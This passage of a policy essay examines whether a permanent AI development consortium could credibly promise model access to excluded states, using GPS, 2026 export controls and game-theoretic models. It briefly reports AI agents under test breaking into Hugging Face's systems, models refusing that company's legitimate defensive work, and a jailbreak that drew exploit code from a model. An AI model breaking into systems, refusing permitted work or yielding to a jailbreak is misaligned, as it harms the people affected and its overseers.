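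India has a similar story, in which the United States supposedly refused its request for GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. The open GPS signal was available in Kargil, with the same deliberate errors as everywhere else. The Americans might have refused India the encrypted signal or other help, but no public record settles what India asked for. In 2006, the Indian government approved its own navigation system, now called NavIC. Its stated purpose was to provide an accurate, Indian-controlled service over India and the surrounding region, since a foreign government might withhold its signal in a conflict.

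NavIC covers only one region and was much cheaper than the global systems. India's government approved about 14 billion rupees for it, roughly $300 million at the time, not counting most of the launch costs. The system has been unreliable. Several of its atomic clocks failed, and in July 2025 only four of the eleven satellites India had launched were providing positions, the minimum a receiver needs.

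The United States had openly degraded the signal for a decade and had said publicly that it could deny the signal region by region. That gave these governments enough reason to build their own systems, even without a proven case of denial, because they were planning for wars in which the Americans might take the other side.

### A share in Intelsat and a promise from Washington

Intelsat gave its users far stronger formal rights than GPS, whose users have no vote, so it is surprising that the GPS promise of access has lasted longer. Intelsat's public service shrank when its leading member lost interest, whereas the GPS signal is still free and has become more accurate.

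The United States has kept its promise of open access to GPS mostly because breaking it would hurt the United States itself. Its own aircraft, banks and telephone networks use the open signal, and extra foreign users add no cost. Other systems also make a cut-off less useful, because a modern phone normally receives GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS together. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their receivers kept using the other systems.

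Votes were still worth having because they gave Intelsat's members a say over charges and ground stations, which GPS users have never had. Equal rates also gave outsiders a claim they could check against what others paid. But the votes were most effective while Intelsat needed its members' traffic and ground stations. Ruritania should want both kinds of protection, and an API on the consortium's own servers might provide neither.

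### Who was content with access

Most states have never built a navigation satellite, though many that depend on GPS could afford at least a regional system. Australia has not built one, and Japan's satellites mainly improve GPS over its own territory. The other global systems belong to great powers that want to guide weapons without American permission, and to the European Union, which also had commercial reasons and could divide the cost among many members. The free signal is a very good bargain for a country that mainly wants to guide ships and taxis and has no reason to expect a war with the United States.

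Communications satellites attracted many more owners than navigation systems did, including developing countries. They were cheaper, a country could order one from a foreign company, and a single satellite could be useful. Navigation needs a constellation, and a country that builds one gets a signal much like the one it already receives for free. Access was most satisfactory where everyone got the same service and there was little to gain from building a second system. Frontier AI is less like this, because so much about a model depends on who trains it.

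Britain helped to build Galileo, but by leaving the European Union it lost its part in developing the encrypted government service. It considered building its own system, which officials expected to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion, and spent tens of millions of pounds on the early design before abandoning it in 2020. British phones still receive Galileo's open signal, and British forces can use encrypted GPS. This access was good enough to stop Britain from building its own system, but Britain had not promised never to build one, and a later government could decide to do so.

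## Access to frontier AI in 2026

In 2026, a few companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models. No treaty obliges them to serve anyone, and no public promise guarantees access as one does for the open GPS signal. A government that wants to use a model opens an account, as a business would, and accepts terms that the company can change.

This usually works well. But several times in 2026, a company or the American government decided that some customers should wait for a model or lose one they already had.

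### Restricted releases

In early April, Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Within two months, its users had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that grants access. Anthropic did not release the model more widely because it lacked safeguards good enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them.

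Some American and British organisations had early access, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not. CPO Magazine describes weeks of European concern about being left behind, during which banks were urged at a meeting to spend far more on security.

Anthropic soon proposed to add about seventy organisations, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials cited security, and that some also feared Anthropic had too little computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. A foreign customer should probably worry more about the shortage of computing power, because better vetting can answer a security objection. When capacity is short, the supplier's own government tends to come first, just as American utilities came first when uranium enrichment ran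 short in 1974.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over fifteen countries, including ENISA. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a scarce tool, but it favours large countries and large suppliers. Losing Ruritania's entire power grid would affect sixty million fewer people than the 100 million in Anthropic's estimate. Ruritania's protection would therefore depend on whether the foreign companies that wrote its software were in the programme.

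OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. It believed that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced security functions to a group of testers at first, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group included the United States government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers and outside developers would get the rest of the model within days.

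Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to early testers and vetted security organisations, which may not resell or share their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Tulsee Doshi, the product's lead, said this approach gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders sooner (Voice of Sikkim, *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*). This limited release was on 30 September. By 13 October, developers and businesses worldwide could buy the model (Gulf News, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses*, 2026).

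The companies made all these decisions themselves, under varying degrees of government pressure, and an organisation they left out could apply again but had no independent body to appeal to. However, they withheld a fairly narrow set of capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted security and biology researchers may use, while the general public can buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3 per cent and the public one 74.6. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that an ordinary customer loses little outside the sensitive fields. A consortium that also wanted to stop its customers from doing AI research would have to restrict far more.

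### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter imposing an export licence requirement on its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, and the order briefly took the models away from everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly ninety minutes to comply. The export controls lasted eighteen days.

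Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*), and more than eighty security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. If other models could do the same work, suspending two models did little for security, but a government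 that believed the Fox Business account had a serious reason to act fast.

Very few people took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks itself, that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce had used a type of private letter that notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

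Commerce's controls may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. The law also covers exports, but a person who sends a question to a model never receives its weights or code. The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to an export. But export rules don't treat ordinary compiled software this way, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little chance to help customers before then.

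The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. Britain is a close US ally, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. That is one unnamed source, but Britain did have to wait with everyone else. Some Glasswing participants kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, though Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* names ENISA among the Europeans who did not benefit.

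Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after government approval on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a "fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases and had promised closer cooperation on future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane finds no criteria for doing so in the department's letter, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The paying customers who had lost access had no part in the settlement.

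Other developers understood the warning. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for companies to show new models to the government up to thirty days before release. The order calls this voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

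The suspension did less damage than it might have because Anthropic's older models kept running. A hospital could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 that evening if its engineers had prepared for the change. Ruritania could ask for a rule that a consortium may withdraw a new model in an emergency but must keep the previous one in service.

### Customers, countries and chips

Commercial rivalry can also end access. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, a popular programming tool that runs on several companies' models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, had just bought Cursor. The proposed date gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice rather than ninety minutes, and Cursor could turn to other developers. A consortium without rivals would not have this motive for ending access, which counts in favour of a monopoly.

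Companies also refuse to serve whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places they serve, and China and Russia are on neither. OpenAI began blocking requests from unlisted countries in July 2024, after about two weeks' warning. In September 2025 Anthropic, citing security, extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in unlisted countries. The Chinese companies among them could use Chinese models instead.

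The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India would have faced a national cap. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, saying that it "stifled American innovation".

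The US government has dropped the caps but still restricts chip sales through private letters to companies. In April 2025 it used one to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By July it had reversed the decision. The caps were unpopular, but Poland knew what its limit would be and had four months to object before the deadline, whereas a buyer that depends on licences doesn't know what it can buy until a licence arrives.

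### Dependency or weakness

Seven months before the June order, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) described the position Britain would find itself in. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. The supplier of an American or Chinese system can copy a country's data, keep the best capabilities for itself or cut the country off, but countries that hold back to stay independent fall behind economically and militarily.

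Both dangers are real, and events in 2026 supported part of the argument about dependency. But most governments are at neither extreme. They can buy from several companies, keep an open model in reserve and use foreign AI more freely in tourism than in defence. Abecassis and colleagues concede that open models may be adequate for many commercial uses. They are most persuasive about public services because, while a company can change its supplier, citizens can't opt out of a tax office or health service that has come to rely on one foreign model.

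As a remedy, they propose a joint project by "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to reach the frontier alone. They reject separate national champions because these would duplicate expensive data centres and still lag behind. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, so partners can split it. They project that the largest training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while a leading cluster of chips will cost over $20 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable and cite other forecasters who expect much higher figures.

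It is less clear that the partners could catch up. In October 2025 the United States had known AI clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 in total. OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which is more than those six countries' known total a year before. Planned European sites could close some of the gap. Abecassis and colleagues also hope to recruit widely, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes researchers who left those countries for California, many of whom may not want to return. The partners would also mostly be running American chips, so they would still need American permission to build the systems meant to end their dependence on the United States.

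Governments have been buying compute. The European Union was planning five "gigafactories" of over 100,000 chips each by 2027, on top of public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. India rents out tens of thousands at subsidised prices. The Gulf states can afford much larger orders but have had to negotiate export licences. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for one Emirati and one Saudi company.

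Some states are also training their own models, generally well behind the frontier. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to anyone. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, which took a little over 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have made the project illegal, though it falls well within Forethought's limit of 10²⁷.

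### Open models as a fallback

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to download, needed a fallback in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. It tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish defence from offence. According to Forlini, it then turned to an open Chinese model. Hugging Face was a legitimate paying customer whose access had not been cut off, and the refusal had nothing to do with its government, but it still could not use Anthropic's models in an emergency.

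Open models are good enough for this because they are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed by about four months. Abecassis and colleagues give three months in one passage and more than six in another, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which abilities one measures. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities if developers train them with those tests in mind. Still, even six months is short compared with the years it would take Ruritania to build anything similar. A usable alternative also gives a customer more bargaining power.

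This protection has gaps. Some licences restrict what Ruritania may do with an open model (Meta's Llama licences, for example, bar most military uses). Many of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them for commercial reasons or on government orders. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as the models become more dangerous. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. A government might want such a model as a backup but also fear that others would use it as a weapon.

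A development monopoly would end the supply of new open models from outsiders above its compute limit. If open models trailed the frontier by four months when the ban took effect and the consortium released no weights, they would trail by sixteen months a year later and by more than ten years after a decade. How soon this mattered would depend on the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, an open model that rivalled leading American ones at the end of 2024. MAGIC's limit would have forbidden that training run. Forethought's would allow one three hundred times as large, so open developers could keep improving their models for some time before reaching it.

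### Why many states are content to buy

Despite these interruptions, foreign customers have better AI than ever and pay less than ever for a given capability. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most of them could manage without it for three or even eighteen days. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Estonia arranged ChatGPT accounts for secondary-school students in 2025, and Iceland began a trial of Claude with its teachers.

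Cost explains much of this. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Google launched Argon at $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million the model writes. It set prices of $4 and $20 from December. Suppose Ruritania's doctors used Argon for a million consultations a month, each with 10,000 tokens of notes and a 1,000-token summary. At the higher prices, the notes would cost $40,000 a month and the summaries $20,000. That is six cents a consultation, or $720,000 a year. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run in 2026 will cost $1.1 billion, about 1,500 times as much.

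Given those figures, no health minister would choose to train a frontier model, and Ruritania's would be right to buy access instead. But competition helps keep the price low. Google, for example, launched Argon at a discount to attract business customers. A state that is happy to buy AI in 2026 depends on several competing sellers and could still build its own model instead. Its satisfaction with that market is weak evidence that it would accept a permanent single seller.

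## Whether the promise of access would be kept

A permanent single seller might treat Ruritania well while it had reasons to. Ruritania would have to rely on those reasons lasting, because no court could force a consortium of powerful states to keep running its models for anyone. Economists call a commitment credible if the party that makes it will still gain by keeping it when the time comes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical promise by China to let Western states develop their own transformative AI even if China developed it first. Once China had done so, little would stop it from changing its mind, and only very robust technical and institutional measures would give the other states much confidence.

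Stafford and Trager look for a promise that the leader would keep without outside enforcement. In their model, a state that has stopped developing AI can start again if the leader stops sharing, and the leader shares to prevent this.

### A deal that the threat of racing enforces

The model, a 2022 draft that Stafford and Trager mark as preliminary, has two players, a leader and a laggard. The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period has three steps:

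1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Chance determines whether each researcher makes a discovery, and whether it causes an accident that harms both states.
3. The state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

One discovery will turn out to be a decisive breakthrough, but nobody knows in advance which one. After it, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss in every later period, and neither state can make further moves.

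Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both states race and never cooperate again, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure of winning, the laggard gets discoveries without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

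Stafford and Trager work through a case in which one period's research costs 1 and the other settings are:

- δ = 0.95: a benefit next period is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now.
- ν = 0.4: a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period.
- θ = 0.1: each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough.
- λφ = 0.25: the expected harm to each state from the accidents of one researching state in one period.
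- α = 0.9: what a discovery pays per period. A sole owner gets all of it, and two owners get half each.
- τ = 1 and κ = 4: what the winner gains and the loser loses in every period after the breakthrough.

Both states keep the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more. Stafford and Trager show this pattern in a chart, and the figures below, from a new calculation with the same settings, reproduce it.

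| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Value to the laggard of racing | Value to the laggard of the deal | Value to the leader of keeping the deal alive | What the leader saves by withholding a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.7 | −2.4 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 24% | −4.7 | −2.4 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 17% | −8.2 | −2.4 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has a good enough chance of winning to make racing worthwhile. When it is two behind, it prefers the deal, but only because racing would be worse. The deal still has a negative value for the laggard, which expects to lose 4 a period once the leader makes the breakthrough, and the shared discoveries don't fully make up for that loss.

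Sharing a discovery halves the leader's income from it, from 0.9 to 0.45 a period. Losing 0.45 in every future period is equivalent to losing about 8.6 today. At a gap of two, the leader accepts that loss because it could lose the breakthrough in a race. At a gap of three, it would rather keep the discovery and risk a race that it would probably win.

If losing the breakthrough reduces the loser's payoff by only 1 per period (κ = 1), the deal fails at every gap between the leader and the laggard. The laggard would accept it at any distance, but the leader has less to fear from defeat, so maintaining the deal is worth only about 7.4 to the leader even when the laggard is one step behind.

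Ruritania is much more than three steps behind. Stafford and Trager find that where AI's everyday benefits are small, a laggard far enough behind gives up without receiving anything. Where the benefits are larger, the leader may still share with a distant laggard if it badly wants to prevent the laggard's accidents. But a consortium that controls the chip supply could prevent Ruritania's experiments without sharing anything. The consortium may not be very worried about those experiments either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

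The deal can survive some secrecy. In one extension of the sharing model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't openly use what it learns, and an accident would expose it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the breakthrough is far off or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. The gap between them then varies, and if it closes completely, the leader has nothing to hand over. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses. Such a deal is still possible under some conditions. Ruritania could not see inside the consortium's laboratories, so it might prefer a promise of delivery by a set date to a promise of a fair share. For example, it could easily check whether the consortium had delivered the weights of a model no more than two years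 old each January.

A newer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no sharing or payments. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and might do either in between. Each firm can resume development whenever it likes, and the prospect of a future race can give both a reason to hold back now. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

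Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If the results do apply, two rivals that fear the same disaster might slow down without a monopoly, which would weaken the case for a permanent one.

### Why payments can stop

Stafford and Trager find that paying a laggard sometimes fails where sharing technology works, although cash seems simpler and passes on less of the ability to build. A laggard that receives only money learns nothing, so the gap grows with each of the leader's discoveries. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, and the leader then has no reason to pay.

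Both sides can foresee this. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The leader makes exactly one discovery a year and pays the laggard at the end of any year in which the laggard did no research. When the gap reaches five, the laggard stops racing whether or not it is paid.

| Gap at the start of the year | Gap when payment is due | Would the leader pay? | What the laggard does |
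|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | No, because the laggard has already given up | Nothing |
| 4 | 5 | No, because the laggard is about to give up anyway | Races at once, since it expects no money |
| 3 | 4 | No, because the laggard will race next year whether or not it is paid | Races at once |
| 2 | 3 | No, for the same reason | Races at once |

This reasoning, from the last step to the first, is called backward induction. The laggard expects that the leader won't pay at the end, so the two states never make the deal, even if both would have liked a binding version. Payment in advance doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. A court that could make the leader pay would solve the problem.

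Payments don't always unravel. If discoveries are rare, a laggard at a gap of four might collect money for many years before the next one, and waiting could be worth more than racing. Stafford and Trager find that payments work and sharing does not for some settings. The reverse is true when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. AI discoveries are coming quickly in 2026, but nobody knows how far off a decisive breakthrough might be.

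In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without learning how it works, for example through an API. They don't model this, but API access may share the weakness of payments. Ruritania's own ability to develop AI would stay roughly the same while the consortium's grew. Each year the consortium would have less to fear from Ruritania resuming its research, and so less reason to keep the service good or cheap.

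There are two objections to this inference. The first is that selling access earns money, whereas a subsidy only costs it, so the consortium would have a commercial reason to keep providing access. That should protect customers who pay the full price, but a monopolist can set that price high and has little commercial reason to serve a poor country cheaply. The second is that people learn from using a powerful model, and may even use it for AI research. Access would then resemble shared technology and might keep the gap from growing. But the consortium would try to block that use, and the more it succeeded, the more access would resemble a cash payment.

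### What the model leaves out

Even a deal that works in the model lasts only until the breakthrough. In the worked case, the leader has a 4 per cent chance of making the breakthrough in each period, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average, or a little over six years if a period is three months. A permanent monopoly would have to keep its promise for generations after the breakthrough, when its AI models would be most valuable and its members most powerful. Neither state can act after the breakthrough in the model, so the model cannot be used to show that access would last under such a monopoly.

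The model also has only two players, while a consortium would deal with well over a hundred excluded states. The consortium might look after those that could plausibly resume development, such as France or Japan if they were outside, and neglect the rest. Or the excluded states might pool their researchers and money and become one much stronger laggard. Stafford and Trager think that some of the same strategic problems arise with larger groups, but their results don't show which of these outcomes is more likely.

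The most important assumption for a permanent ban is that the laggard never loses its skill. It can stop for fifty periods and return to research with the same 40 per cent chance of a discovery. A real ban would make Ruritania's researchers leave or forget. Stafford and Trager don't consider this variation, but under their payoffs, if the laggard's chance fell to 20 per cent and the other settings of the worked case stayed the same, the leader would break the deal at every gap, including a gap of one. It would rather face a competitor that makes a discovery every five periods than give away a discovery every two or three.

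In this model, the promise is credible because excluded states could build frontier AI themselves. A ban that removed this ability would reduce what the leader was willing to offer, though the leader might still keep that less generous deal.

### Possible substitutes for the threat to build

A state that threatens to resume research may benefit from carrying out the threat, which makes the threat believable, and it may end up with its own AI system. The published plans contain several other ways to make a consortium keep its promise, but few of them have either advantage.

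Votes would be the easiest concession to grant. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and suggests that the United States might have to share power to persuade another state to give up an advanced AI programme. This could mean sharing technology, national security capabilities or rights of control. Ruritania could ask for a rule that a cut-off takes effect only if half the excluded states, voting as a group, agree. This would make a hasty or petty cut-off less likely. But whoever runs the data centres could ignore the vote, and winning it would not help Ruritania build anything.

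Splitting the model weights among several states gives more protection, at least to the states that hold the parts. Cryptographers can divide a secret among nine holders so that any six can reconstruct it and any five learn nothing. Under the two-thirds rule in Forethought's fuller proposal, the eight founders other than the United States could therefore decrypt the model without American consent. Half the project's computing power would be on their territory. If the consortium broke down, they would have a finished frontier model and machines to continue training it.

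It is uncertain whether splitting the decryption key would work in practice. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever operates the machines might copy it then. The arrangement would also have to cover each new model. Ruritania would gain only if excluded states held parts of the key too. If they held enough parts to block decryption, they would have a veto. If they held enough to decrypt the model, they could leave with it, so the consortium would probably refuse.

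A kill switch gives a state leverage but not the ability to build frontier AI itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a version in which each bloc of states could withhold the digital licences that the others' AI chips need. These chips, which are still only a proposal, would have a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to withhold licences often, but the option would give lagging states something to bargain with when they want the leaders to slow down or share technology.

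A small state would find this threat hard to use. If Ruritania shut down the consortium's data centres over a price increase, its own hospitals would lose their service too, and every other customer would blame Ruritania. The consortium could safely assume that Ruritania would do this only in an extreme dispute.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. All of those states would have to agree before anyone could disable it. That would give Ruritania less bargaining power but much more security, especially if the licensing states were rivals.

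Some states have leverage through the chip supply. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so even a superpower needs its partners. A state that could make its own chips could also leave an agreement gradually, by producing chips without the agreed restrictions. Control over chips therefore preserves part of a state's ability to build frontier AI, but this leverage works slowly, because a consortium could run for years on the chips it already had. The leverage also might not last. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. This would make the ban harder to break, but it would also remove one of the few remaining ways to resist the consortium.

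Ruritania makes no chips, but Forethought lists some cruder forms of pressure it could use, such as forbidding its citizens to work on the project or closing its market to AI products. Neither would worry the consortium much if Ruritania acted alone, and closing the market would mostly hurt Ruritania, since it could not buy from anyone else. A hundred excluded states acting together would be harder to ignore. Aarne and Petrie argue that lagging states may do better to use their military and economic leverage early, before the leaders' advantage becomes overwhelming. Ruritania's best opportunity to use its leverage would be before it signed the treaty.

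Reserves of weights and compute protect supply for a time. Aarne and Petrie describe an unusually strong sealed server, from which the developer could not take the model back. The chips could also carry a permanent permission, which no later rule could cancel, to run models that testers had found safe. The consortium would still be cautious about which models it released this way, since an attacker might break the seal.

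Like the uranium in the IAEA's fuel bank, a stored model gives a state time to find another supply, but unlike uranium it loses value in storage. Ruritania might have to rely on the stored model for a decade while rebuilding its research community. The weights would restore some of Ruritania's ability to build models if it could train them further, but Aarne and Petrie's sealed version would prevent further training.

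Keeping skilled people would do the most to preserve Ruritania's ability to build frontier AI. It could keep a national team that trained models just below the legal limit, and send engineers to the consortium with a guaranteed right to return and work in the field. Ruritania would still need chips, and eventually permission, but it could resume frontier work much sooner than a country without such people. MAGIC's secrecy rules and non-compete clauses would rule out most of this.

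Such rules are reasonable, because if twenty states kept teams that could reach the frontier within a year, the consortium would have twenty potential rivals, and each state would watch the others for signs of preparation. The planners of 1946 accepted a similar danger when they proposed to spread atomic plants among many countries. Granting votes and sealed reserves would put the consortium's monopoly at much less risk, but Ruritania would still depend on the members' continued cooperation.

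### Leaving a permanent treaty

The promise would matter less if Ruritania could leave when the consortium broke its promise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how comparable treaties end, including arms control treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the NPT and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and agreements on biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly specify how long it lasts and how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

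A treaty can also omit any right to leave, as the United Nations Charter does. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) then supplies the rules, and several of its articles would matter to Ruritania:

- Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Any one party could therefore refuse.
- Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that is silent on the matter unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It would be hard to find that intention in a treaty that calls itself permanent.
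- Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, it affects an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.
- Under Article 60, a serious breach by one party can allow others to suspend or end the treaty.

Ruritania might argue under Article 62 that better algorithms had turned a ban on billion-dollar projects into a ban on ordinary university research. The consortium could answer that everybody had foreseen this, especially if the treaty provided for a falling compute limit. Finke thinks the article would more plausibly apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

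Article 60 fits a broken promise of access better, but Ruritania would have to show that a state had committed the breach. A consortium with its own legal personality might have stopped the service without any member breaking the treaty. The drafters could solve this with a clause that lifts the ban on development for any state whose access stops for more than, say, ninety days without the approval of an independent tribunal.

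Finke recommends a much shorter commitment for a different kind of agreement, a cap on the compute that signatories may use for training. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when states could safely relax the limits. If states could not agree on the conditions for relaxing them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary events, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, about the time that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

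Finke includes the right to withdraw mainly because a state outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and would not recommend it if no such state existed. That makes sense for a cap that restricts every state. But under a monopoly that every state had joined, Ruritania would, by the same reasoning, lose its right to leave just when it had no outside supplier.

The best-known withdrawals show that a state leaving a treaty also needs the means to build what the treaty restricted. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it could begin building the battleship *Yamato* three years later because it had the shipyards and naval engineers. The United States already had a missile defence programme under way when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, although many other parties dispute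 that it was valid. It had a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and tested a bomb in 2006.

After thirty years of a ban, Ruritania would have no equivalent. It could lose its API access and chip imports as soon as it gave notice that it was leaving, and the other parties could use the notice period to prepare sanctions. A right to leave would be more useful if a departing state could take weights, training code and chips with it and keep its API access for several years. The consortium would object that this made leaving too attractive.

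A fixed term has a similar limitation. It would give Ruritania a regular chance to refuse renewal, which the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995. But if no excluded state could build frontier AI after the treaty expired, the consortium would remain the only supplier and could wait for those states to sign again.

### Who could correct the consortium

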